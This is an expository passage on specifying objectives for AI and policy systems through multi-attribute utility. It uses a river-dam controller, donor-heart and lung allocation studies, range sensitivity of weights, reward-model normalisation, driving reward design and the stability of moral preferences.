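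The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes. A weak system, or one that developers stop early, may produce only the gains. The assumption that attributes always compete is also stronger than it looks. When the reservoir is full and has to spill, releasing cool water doesn't reduce electricity generation, so the controller's objective doesn't favour withholding it. But the objective doesn't favour keeping the river cool either, so the eggs are safe only while meeting their needs doesn't reduce generation.

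One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly when the others are at those levels. This is difficult because the machine has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. Researchers who work on limiting a system's impact try to do this by restricting how much the system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do robustly.

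The other remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each review, they include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in utility per unit of the constraint used up. In the website example, income and engagement start out seven times as sensitive as variety and well-being, so the machine should pursue them first. When all four attributes are at 5, they are equally sensitive, and the designer should stop. Regular revision guarantees an improvement only if the machine works slowly compared with the reviews and never sacrifices an ignored attribute without getting something for it. Without the second condition, the machine could destroy a great deal of variety for a tiny increase in income, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies does better still, because the process converges to the best possible state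 if the machine holds the unmentioned attributes constant and each review puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the objective.

Both versions of the review require people to know how much they currently care about the attributes missing from the objective. This is realistic when an attribute is missing because it is hard to measure or put into a formula, but much less so when nobody has thought of it. In that case, people learn of the attribute from the damage, and a yearly review would not reveal the dead eggs until long after the controller had adopted its schedule.

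### The same objective written in different ways

Even a complete list of objectives leaves open how to turn each one into a number. Suppose one gate policy floods ten homes every year, and another floods none for 99 years and 900 in the hundredth. The second policy is better by average homes flooded per decade, at 90 against 100, but far worse by homes flooded in the worst year. Both attributes are fair readings of "fewer floods", and a townsman who agreed to one might easily have agreed to the other.

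Quinn and colleagues found the same problem in a real river system in a 2017 study called *Rival framings*. They used a computer to search for ways of running the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, where planners want hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. They repeated the search with several different formulas for these objectives. The resulting policies differed, and some behaved in ways the planners would not have wanted. In particular, policies that minimised expected flood damage raised the risk of a catastrophic flood in return for more hydropower.

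All of those formulas included flooding, so a check for missing objectives would have passed them. Comparing the policies exposed the difference. An AI developer could do the same by training small versions of a system on two or three plausible formulas for each objective. Where the resulting policies differ in ways stakeholders care about, the developer can show them the difference and ask which they meant.

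### Asking about outcomes in heart transplantation

The most complete attempt so far to elicit ends and then search for a policy concerns donor hearts. The United States has far fewer donor organs than patients who need them, and studies of what the public wants have usually asked about individual patients, such as which of two people should get a kidney, or whether blood type matters more than distance in ranking candidates. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that such questions confuse means with ends. A rule for choosing between patients is a means to ends such as longer lives for recipients and fewer deaths among those waiting, and hardly anyone can work out in their head how a rule about blood type would affect those ends.

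They therefore asked people to compare whole systems, each described by six yearly outcomes. In one pair, the second system gave 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it performed 95 fewer transplants a year, and the transplant rate for patients from poor communities was 57.2% instead of 62.6%. Respondents could choose either system or say the two were too close to call. The systems were hypothetical, and their outcomes did not have to be achievable under any actual allocation rule.

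The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes after each has been put on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone prefers system $x$ to system $y$, their weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w\cdot(x-y)\ge 0,$$

which rules out every set of weights on the wrong side of a dividing plane. For up to 30 questions, the program picks pairs whose plane cuts near the middle of whatever region remains. If the region is still too large, a slower procedure sorts small samples of candidate systems and eliminates those that the answers already show to be inferior. For a person who answers consistently, this guarantees weights within a distance of 0.05 of the true ones.

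The survey went to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. They needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten more random questions to test the weights. The weights predicted the answer exactly 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% without the pairs that people called too close. If predictions that miss by no more than 0.1 of utility also count as correct, agreement rises to 91.2%. This allowance is generous, since the two best practical policies in the study later differed by only 0.011.

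Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and searched for an allocation policy that would score well on that average. They first used data from January to March 2019 to calculate which patients should have received the hearts, given full knowledge of later events. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices using only the information available at the time. They tested this policy in a simulation that replayed the donors and patients of April to December 2019. The simulation compared it with current American policy, a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and the best allocation in hindsight.

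| Outcome | Mean weight | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of patients not transplanted | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
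| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reaches 0.95 of the best possible score, compared with 0.66 for current policy. Most of that improvement does not depend on the survey, because the rule based on life years alone reaches 0.92 and so achieves about nine tenths of the gain. The other five weights mainly add fairness. The optimised policy gives more transplants to both disadvantaged groups than the simple rule does, but yields about a tenth of a year less life per heart.

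The 26 respondents are a weak basis for national policy. Fourteen had doctorates and 15 lived in the American Northeast. Another 22 people quit the survey after an average of 8.3 questions, so the weights come only from those willing to finish. The weights also varied considerably between respondents. The weight on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

The simulation replays one year, so it can't show how hospitals would change their behaviour under a new rule. Its life years are predictions, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. A policy that picks patients by these predictions will tend to favour those whose benefit is overestimated, a bias known as the optimiser's curse. Current policy doesn't have this bias, so it could explain part of the apparent doubling in life years, although it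 is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

The optimised policy does worse than current policy on only one outcome, distance. Hearts travel 731 miles instead of 610, a rise of 20%. Distance is mostly a means. People care about it because a heart survives less than four hours outside the body, so a longer journey carries a higher risk of damage or waste. If the predicted life years already allow for that risk, the small weight of 0.04 on distance is reasonable and may even double-count the harm. If they don't, the policy worsens an outcome that respondents would have weighted much more heavily if the survey had described it as failed transplants.

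Asking only about totals can also miss something people value. Suppose a policy gained its life years by passing over nearly every patient above 60. None of the six outcomes would measure this directly, and a respondent comparing two systems would have no way to object. Age would come up at once in a comparison between two patients. For some people, not being refused treatment because of age is an end in itself. Questions about outcomes are better for setting the weights, but designers still need to show people individual decisions to find out whether an outcome is missing.

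### How many questions it would take to assume less

The weighted sum is a strong assumption. Assuming only that people prefer more of each good thing to less is safer. But Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, under this weaker assumption, finding the option that exactly maximises the combined utility of just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives $d$.

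The proof uses a set of options, one for each way of choosing half of the objectives. Each option scores equally well on every objective in its half and zero on the rest. No option in the set is at least as good as another on every objective, so a person who wants more of everything could still accept or reject each one independently. To find an option that both people accept, they have to compare their lists of accepted and rejected options, which can be arbitrary. A standard result in computer science shows that this takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists. There are 20 options for 6 objectives, 184,756 for 20 objectives, and about 138 billion for 40 objectives, while an answer to a question with three possible replies carries less than 1.6 bits.

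The result concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case. Real preferences are much more regular than two arbitrary lists, and an approximately good option may be far easier to find. The heart study had only six objectives, far too few for the numbers to become impossibly large. Curved scores are also manageable, since they need only a few more questions per attribute than a weighted sum of raw outcomes. The proof does rule out a general method that can learn every possible set of sensible preferences from a reasonable number of questions. Whoever sets an AI system's objective therefore has to assume some structure, and attributes at least let stakeholders see that structure and dispute it.

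### Whether scores lose what people mean

Some researchers think the whole approach records the wrong thing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences do not capture the rich content of human values, and that a single utility scale ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) proposes collecting values as short texts that describe what a person pays attention to when making a choice.

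Two anglers illustrate the objection. Both give fish a weight of 0.6, but one sells his catch and the other wants the wild run that her grandparents fished to survive. They agree completely on the four plans. Then a search finds a policy that ruins the spawning grounds and replaces the lost fish with hatchery salmon. He is content and she is appalled, but the value model gives the policy the same score for both of them. The weight does not record why each angler values fish, and this did not matter until a person or an AI system looked beyond the four plans.

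A decision analyst can reply that numbers are assigned only after people have explained what they value. If asked why she wants salmon, the second angler would have said that she wants wild ones, and the attribute would then have been the number of wild fish. If she says that no amount of electricity could make up for losing the run, the analyst can require every policy to preserve it and leave its survival out of the weighted sum. A text in her own words would not settle the trade-offs either. Someone still has to decide how much power to give up for a slightly larger run, and if a language model makes that decision from the text, nobody can check how much weight it gave to each.

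The heart study offers a small piece of evidence for this reply. Thirteen of the respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the earlier answers, and had them predict the test answers. The weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time. The best language model was right 73.1% of the time, or 79.2% when also given the person's weights. With 130 test answers, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers, so the experiment shows only that the explanations did not visibly help. It couldn't have shown much more, because every question was about the same six outcomes, and reasons are most useful when a policy does something that the outcomes do not cover.

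The reply therefore rebuts the claim that elicitation ignores what people mean, but only if the interviews happen and their results are kept. In a public decision, the analyst who heard the angler say "wild" is usually still present when the authority chooses, whereas a training process receives only the score. Developers could, with little effort, keep the reasons together with the weights and have people or a separate model check new behaviour against those reasons.

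The practice of choosing attributes carries over to AI systems with some changes. Tracing means back to ends matters more when a system searches for plans than when people choose from a list, because a search will find plans that achieve the means without serving the ends. Designers also cannot drop whatever is the same across the alternatives, as an analyst may, because nobody has seen the alternatives. They have to ask what the system could affect, including things that no current option disturbs. For each of these, they can add an attribute, set a limit, or at least measure it while the system runs, so that, for example, the river's temperature is recorded before the salmon fail to return.

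## Why a weight means nothing without its range

If the authority adds river temperature to the gate controller's objective, the weight on temperature will depend on the worst and best temperatures the analyst chooses. If a planner says that power "counts for 35%" without giving a range, nobody can work out how many salmon she would give up for a gigawatt-hour.

### Keeping a gigawatt-hour worth the same

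Suppose the authority averages the weights of the power users and the anglers, which gives 0.35 for power, 0.35 for fish and 0.30 for flood safety. The high dam generates 300 gigawatt-hours a year. The undammed river generates none but has 30,000 more salmon. Because power and fish have equal weights, 300 gigawatt-hours a year are worth 30,000 salmon. If scores rise in a straight line, one gigawatt-hour a year is worth 100 salmon.

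In general, if attribute $i$ has weight $w_i$ and a range of length $R_i$, each unit of it adds $100\,w_i/R_i$ to the total. Now suppose the range becomes $k$ times as long. People care about each unit as much as before, so its worth relative to the other attributes has to stay the same. The new weight $w_i'$ must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{w_i'}{kR_i}=\frac{w_i}{R_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i'=k\,w_i.$$

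The weights no longer add up to 1, so the analyst divides each of them by their new sum.

Suppose engineers propose a plan E, with three high dams in a row that generate 900 gigawatt-hours. This triples the power range, so the weight on power must also triple to keep a gigawatt-hour worth 100 salmon. The raw weights become 1.05, 0.35 and 0.30, or about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.18 after dividing by their sum of 1.70. A respondent who keeps the weight on power at 0.35 has cut the value of a gigawatt-hour to 33 salmon, probably without noticing.

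Keeping the old weights can change the decision. Suppose plan E leaves as few salmon as the high dam and as many floods as the undammed river. With the corrected weights, E scores 62, ahead of the lower dam with a fish ladder (plan C) at 36 and the half-empty reservoir (plan D) at 32. With the old weights, D comes first with 45, C gets 44 and E gets 35. If the authority then rejects E as too expensive but keeps the longer scale, the old weights still put D ahead of C, although C led by six points before anyone thought of E.

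Linear scores give the 900th gigawatt-hour the same value as the first, which is doubtful. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive a version of the rule for curved scores, in which the weight grows in proportion to the value the range covers rather than the range's physical length. If the second and third 300 gigawatt-hours are each worth half as much as the first 300, the value covered only doubles, and the weight on power should rise to 0.52.

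### People change their weights too little

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt also tested whether people follow the rule. Students weighted six features of flats and six features of sites for a gas plant, then weighted them again after the range of one feature changed. For example, the worst neighbourhood for a flat might have 15 break-ins a year instead of 20. The students had instructions to take ranges into account. Of 40 new weights from 20 students, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. But the required changes were small, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real adjustment.

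A second experiment made the change much larger. Students read that someone considered fuel economy twice as important as weight when choosing among cars that got 10 to 30 miles per gallon. Then every car's mileage doubled, which also doubled the range. The ratio should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1, but 24 of the 34 students in one group said nothing needed to change. Most students in a second group, who had different instructions, lowered the ratio.

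The car question has a flaw, though. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves twice as much fuel per mile as going from 20 to 60, so a student thinking about fuel bills had a good reason to lower the ratio. The experimenters had specified scores that rose evenly with mileage, but students could easily have overlooked what that implied.

In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) later measured the size of the error. They varied the ranges and compared weights from directly stated ratios of importance with weights from a regression procedure. Both sets of weights changed too little, and the directly stated ones fell further short. They used an index that compares the actual change in $w/(1-w)$ with the change the rule requires, so it is 0 when people do not adjust at all and 1 when they adjust fully. Monat (2009), in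 *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments on three methods. Direct ratings of importance scored only 0.12 on the index, swing weights scored 0.62, and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing a person would give up for another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer attributes the difference to people paying more attention to ranges when a question makes them compare a gain on one attribute with a gain on another. An example is "Would you rather have 300 more gigawatt-hours or 30,000 more salmon?", whereas "How important is power?" involves no such comparison.

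Applied to the river after the power range triples, these results would mean the following.

| How people set the weight | Index | New weight on power | Salmon per gigawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.35 | 33 |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.40 | 41 |
| Average in the 1993 study | 0.34 | 0.47 | 56 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Trade-off questions, best result | 0.78 | 0.58 | 85 |
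| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.62 | 100 |

Swing weighting removes most of the error but still undervalues electricity by a quarter. Trade-off questions account for ranges slightly better but are biased toward the most important attribute, giving it more weight than either of the other methods did. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found that the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) was significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing or trade-off questions, even though Lin used a version in which people evaluate the options before weighting the criteria, which one might expect to help.

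Monat thinks analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights to the range of the options. He would let people say how important each attribute is in general and score the options on a scale from the worst to the best level they can think of. He tested this on 42 people with three cars whose prices differed by only $200. Six people ranked a Cavalier above a Saturn that cost $100 more but was slightly better on mileage and style when he used swing weights, and nobody did when he used general weights and the wider scales. Where the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight on the $200 difference was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.36 for price in general, compared with 0.11 where they agreed.

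Someone who doesn't care about style could reasonably save the $100, so the Saturn isn't clearly the right answer. Still, a weight of 0.33 on $200 looks like a failure to adjust. People have very different scales in mind, which is a problem for Monat's remedy. The worst price they could think of for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Two buyers who both give price a weight of 0.3, one over a range of $12,000 and the other over $50,000, disagree by a factor of about four on what a dollar is worth compared with a full swing on everything else. An analyst who uses general weights therefore has to record each person's range as well.

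These errors often do no harm when there are few options. In the study of flats and gas plants, using the students' own revised weights instead of the correct ones changed the best option in only three cases out of 40. The errors are more likely to do harm in a search over millions of policies, because the search can find policies that score well only because an attribute has the wrong weight.

### How distance came to be 81% of a lung score

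Until recently, the United States ranked patients for donated lungs by strict categories. Patients whose hospital was within 250 nautical miles of the donor came before everyone in the next zone, no matter how ill those patients were. Officials preparing to replace the categories with a points score wanted to know how much each factor counted under the existing rules. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked this out from the rankings.

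They took 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors from 2018, with an average of 402 patients each. The method treats every list as if it came from a hidden score $V_j$ for each patient $j$, plus some random noise. The probability that patient $j$ comes first is

$$\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}},$$

where the sum covers everyone on the list. The same formula then gives the probability of coming second among those who remain, and so on down the list. The score $V_j$ is a sum of four terms, for medical priority, distance, age and blood type, and the computer looks for the coefficients that make the real lists most probable. With only two patients, this is the same formula that developers use to fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers.

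The fitted score rose by 0.040 for each point of medical priority (scored from 0 to 100) and fell by 0.007 for each nautical mile of distance. Being 143 miles closer therefore raised a patient's score as much as 25 more points of medical priority. To measure each attribute's importance, Stewart and colleagues multiplied its coefficient by its full range. The longest distance in the data was 4,415 miles, so distance could change the score by 30.9 points. Medical priority could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6.

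Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, published the resulting shares, including 81% for proximity. According to a footnote, this figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 miles away, which might not be feasible. Less extreme distances gave a share "far less than 81%", and the published coefficients show how fast the share falls as the range of distances narrows.

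| Attribute | Share, distances up to 4,415 miles | Up to 1,000 miles | Up to 500 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 81% | 48% | 32% |
| Medical priority | 10% | 27% | 35% |
| Blood type | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| Age | 4% | 11% | 15% |

All three columns describe the same score and rank any list of patients in the same order. They differ only in the longest distance considered.

Alcorn puts the 81% next to the results of a public exercise in which 196 people compared criteria in pairs using AHP. With each group of participants counted equally, they gave efficient placement of organs, the nearest equivalent to proximity, a weight of 10%. The AHP questions asked how important each factor should be, not how much a stated number of miles should count, so the old rules did not necessarily value proximity eight times as much as the public did. Proximity would have a 10% share of the old score only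 if the longest distance were about 120 miles. Participants probably had longer journeys in mind, so the public and the old rules probably did disagree, but the two percentages can't show by how much. The two exercises also covered somewhat different criteria.

Even the rate of 143 miles for 25 points is an average over a policy that never used such a rate. Under the old rules, distance made no difference within a zone, but crossing a zone's border outweighed everything else. The fitted score put about 90% of pairs of patients in the same order as the actual rankings. But it would move a very ill patient 251 miles away ahead of a much less ill one at 200 miles, which the old rules never allowed. Stewart and colleagues warn that the inferred values may not be the ones policymakers intended.

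### When an AI system leaves the range

Suppose a gate controller in training generates 500 gigawatt-hours, or floods more homes than any of the four plans would. The stakeholders never said what those levels were worth to them, but the reward function still has to score them.

If the programmer lets the straight lines continue, the old exchange rates apply without limit. Under the averaged weights, going from 0 to 300 gigawatt-hours adds 35 points, and going from the worst flood record to the best adds 30. A policy that generated 900 gigawatt-hours could therefore worsen flooding by more than three times the range people had considered and still raise the total score. If the programmer instead limits every score to between 0 and 100, power beyond 300 gigawatt-hours adds no points. But once flooding reaches the worst level in the range, further flooding doesn't lower the score, so the controller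 has no reason to prevent it.

Combined reward models raise the same problem in a less visible form. Reward models can differ greatly in how widely their scores spread, so developers often normalise the scores before adding them, for example by subtracting the average $\mu_i$ over a set of reference answers and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

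One raw point from model $i$ is now worth $w_i/\sigma_i$, so the standard deviation plays the role that the range played in the river example. Suppose a developer gives equal weights to helpfulness, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, and harmlessness, whose scores hardly vary on everyday questions and have a standard deviation of 0.5. One raw point of harmlessness can then offset four of helpfulness. If the developer later adds dangerous requests to the reference set and the standard deviation for harmlessness rises to 2, one point of harmlessness offsets only one of helpfulness. Changing the reference set has cut the relative worth of a harmlessness point by three quarters, even though the weights are still equal.

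Normalising each score separately among a few answers to the same question can be worse. If all the answers are almost equally safe, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a trivial difference in safety into a large one. Monat's buyers made a similar mistake when they gave a third of the weight to $200. Normalising the combined total instead avoids this, because it doesn't change the exchange rates between the scores.

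Keeping the raw scores only partly solves the problem, because they measure how often judges prefer one answer to another, not how much they value the difference. In the standard formula for fitting a reward model, a one-point gap means that about 73% of judges would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, while judges may be split over a subtle error in a drug dose. The spelling mistake then produces the larger gap, although the wrong dose could do far more harm.

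### What rewards for self-driving cars implied

Turning a reward into a rate in familiar units can expose mistakes that are hard to see in the weights. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points in a crash. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres, whereas ordinary drivers go hundreds of thousands of kilometres between crashes. The mistake is easy to miss because the penalty looks overwhelming on a one-kilometre trip.

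Knox and colleagues made this kind of calculation for published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They compared a successful trip, a crash and a car that never moves, then found the crash rate at which each reward function scored driving and staying put equally. Nine of the reward functions came with enough detail for this test. Even the strictest of them scored driving above staying put until the crash rate reached about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

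The trained cars didn't necessarily crash that often, because a policy that never crashes still earns more than one that does. These were also research systems, so their rewards are poor evidence about the cars now on public roads. The mistake matters when safety and progress conflict, because a system maximizing the reward will then accept far too much risk. In a 2024 review of reward functions for autonomous driving, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner still listed the way designers combine objectives among the main weaknesses, along with rewards that ignore the driving situation.

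### Rates, limits and new questions

The simplest precaution is to record **exchange rates in natural units**. "One gigawatt-hour is worth 100 salmon" stays true when the scoring range changes, and an angler can object to it without knowing how the scores work. Chatbot developers could similarly show people pairs of answers that receive equal reward, such as a blunt correct answer and a more tactful one with a small error. If people clearly prefer one, the reward's exchange rate is wrong. Natural units prevent mistakes in rescaling, but a rate elicited between 0 and 300 gigawatt-hours still can't be relied on at 900.

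Hard limits at the edges of the elicited range address that danger directly. The controller should not be allowed to make flooding worse than the worst level people considered. It may produce more power than the best level they considered, but it should get no extra credit for doing so. These limits give up some real gains and require a way to predict floods. They also create sharp boundaries like the old lung zones, where one mile could outweigh any difference in medical need. A policy that flooded one home more than the limit would be ruled out even if it saved every salmon in the river. That is tolerable if people treat the limit as the edge of what they were asked about and can move it later.

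To move a limit, the analyst has to ask people new questions about levels beyond the old range. The experiments suggest that asking people to revise their weights would work badly. Asking about the new step itself is better, such as how many salmon they would give up to go from 300 to 900 gigawatt-hours. Developers can find out which steps to ask about by training a trial version and recording the levels it reaches. But a more capable system may go further, and people's answers become less dependable as the levels become less familiar. New questions therefore can't replace the limits, which have to stay in place while people think about their answers.

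The range rule applies unchanged to AI systems, because it is arithmetic. Designers usually take the range from the listed alternatives, but a system that searches for policies has no such list. Its designers have to choose the range themselves, publish it with the weights, and keep the system from earning reward for levels outside it until they have asked people how much they value those levels.

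## What to do when people's weights change

Better questions make a weight more accurate on the day an analyst asks for it, but an angler may still give fish a weight of 0.60 on Monday and 0.52 on Friday when shown the same plans and ranges. How the analyst should respond depends on why the weight changed.

A stakeholder may give fish a different weight on Friday than she did on Monday for several reasons. She may have only a rough sense of how much she values fish relative to other outcomes, so her answer varies each time she tries to put a number on it. This variation is noise, and the average of several answers is better than any one of them. Or the analyst may have asked her on Monday how important fish were, and on Friday how much power she would give up for them. The method then changed her answer, and an average would only blend two biases. Or she may have learned something on Wednesday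 evening from a neighbour whose house had flooded, in which case Friday's weight should replace Monday's.

Changing the wording of a question can change people's answers, just as stretching a range or splitting an attribute can. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When they were described in terms of deaths, 78% of another group preferred the gamble. Each group might well have given the same answers a week later, so repeating a question in the same words can't reveal this kind of bias.

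### The same kidney question, asked again

Repeating a question reveals noise in people's answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions up to ten times in two weeks. Each question described two imaginary patients, with details such as expected years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and asked which of them should get the only available kidney. Six of the 60 questions in each session appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order to make the repeats harder to recognise.

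The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. They departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three repeated questions where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided people. Only five people never changed an answer. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because on the divisive questions the unusual answers took longer, a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted weights to each person's choices, and found that answers changed more often when the two patients' weighted totals were nearly equal.

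Some of this change may be due to indifference. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick either without contradicting herself, although Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients do care which of them is picked.

They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73% to 75%. People therefore seem to differ from themselves almost as much as from each other, partly because the single-session models are noisy. A simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error reached only about 88% agreement, so more than half of the 20 points of disagreement between a person's sessions come from fitting a model to so few answers. The models of different people were less noisy because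 they drew on all of each person's sessions.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Each patient now had eight features, and the six repeated questions appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

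Someone who tossed a coin every time would score 34% to 38% on this measure, not 50%, because the "usual" answer is whichever one came up more often. On the least stable question, the average person's score was more than half of what coin-tossing would produce.

Keswani and colleagues then divided people by how steady their answers were and how steady the models fitted to those answers were. The 147 who were steady on both counts relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, since it is easier to compare one feature than eight, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and their choices would look the same either way. The 153 who were unsteady on both counts kept using many features and changing how much each one mattered.

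This unsteadiness made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from her usual answer one time in five, even a perfect model of her preferences would be wrong that often. But in three out of four tests on the unsteady group, errors also became more common as more questions passed since training. Constant noise wouldn't cause that, so some of these people's preferences had probably drifted within two weeks.

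These results are a problem for anyone who sets an AI system's objective from a single survey. Close comparisons reveal the most about a person's weights, because a question with an obvious answer rules out few possible weights, but they are also the questions on which people's answers change. The heart transplant survey relied on close comparisons, and its guarantee of accurate weights assumed a level of consistency that few people may have.

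### Changing one's mind while explaining it

It is easier to see that people are learning when they explain their choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney decisions and asked for their reasons. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their view. One said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but then used them in a comparison as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. A survey that recorded only choices would have made this person look inconsistent.

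Twenty interviews can't show how often this happens, and asking for reasons may have prompted some of the changes. People also found it hard to state weights. Although many said that assigning weights to features was closest to how they decided, they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

People can seem to change their weights when they haven't. One person reported giving more weight to waiting time in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other ways. An additive model can describe this with fixed weights, because a feature with a small weight can decide the choice when the other features are nearly equal.

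### When a change does no harm

An analyst can often ignore a change in the weights, as the earlier tests on the river showed. To find the whole range over which one plan stays best, keep the weight on flood safety at 0.30 and let $p$ be the weight on power, so that fish get $0.70-p$. The four totals are then

$$A=12+100p,\quad B=70-100p,\quad C=57+10p,\quad D=51+10p.$$

Plan C, the lower dam with a fish ladder, beats B when $p$ is above about 0.12, beats A when $p$ is below 0.50, and always beats D by six points. If someone's weight on power shifts between 0.2 and 0.4, C still wins, so the analyst has no reason to ask again.

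The anglers, at 0.10, are close to the point where C replaces B as the best option, so noise can easily change their first choice. But picking the wrong one of the two would lose them only about two points.

The loss is small for a general reason. Suppose the true weights are $w$ and the analyst uses $w'$. Let $a$ be the option that is best under the true weights and $b$ the one that wins under the wrong ones. Since $b$ scores at least as high as $a$ under $w'$, the loss from choosing $b$ satisfies

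$$V_w(a)-V_w(b)\;\le\;\sum_i (w_i-w'_i)\,\bigl(v_i(a)-v_i(b)\bigr).$$

If a mistake puts weight $\delta$ on the wrong attribute, and scores run from 0 to 100, the loss is at most $200\delta$, or 4 points for a mistake of 0.02. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum, because value falls slowly as one moves away from the best choice. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards discuss it in their textbook *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986).

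Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He looked at cases where people predicted a measurable outcome, such as graduate students' performance, from several indicators. Adding up the indicators with equal weights predicted better than human judges, and often about as well as statistically fitted weights. Equal weights also give a sensible answer for the river, where they choose C.

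Dawes's result depends on the indicators mostly rising and falling together. Students with good grades tend to have good test scores, so almost any positive weights will rank them similarly. But river plans that produce more power tend to leave fewer fish, so their ranking depends more on the weights. Once an analyst has removed every plan that another plan beats or matches on all attributes, the remaining plans form the efficient frontier, where improving on one attribute means losing on another.

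### When a tiny change flips the policy

On some frontiers, a tiny change in weight produces a completely different policy. Suppose flooding is the same under every gate policy, and the controller can trade power for fish at a constant rate, so that the two scores always add up to 100. If $x$ is the power score and $w$ the weight on power, the total is

$$wx+(1-w)(100-x)=100(1-w)+(2w-1)x.$$

Each extra point of power raises the total if $w$, the weight on power, is above 0.5 and lowers it if $w$ is below 0.5. The best policy therefore switches from all fish and no power at 0.49 to all power and no fish at 0.51. People whose weights are near 0.5 can't state them precisely enough to determine which policy is best.

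The maximum is still flat, because someone whose true weight on power is 0.51 loses only two points if the controller runs the river for fish. But 0.51 may be a town's average, and a power user with a weight of 0.9 loses 80 points if that average falls to 0.49 and the controller switches to fish. The controller's behaviour can therefore change greatly while the total barely moves.

The flip disappears if the frontier bulges outwards. Suppose the best available scores $x$ for power and $y$ for fish lie on a quarter circle, $x^2+y^2=100^2$. The best policy is then at

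$$x=\frac{100\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}.$$

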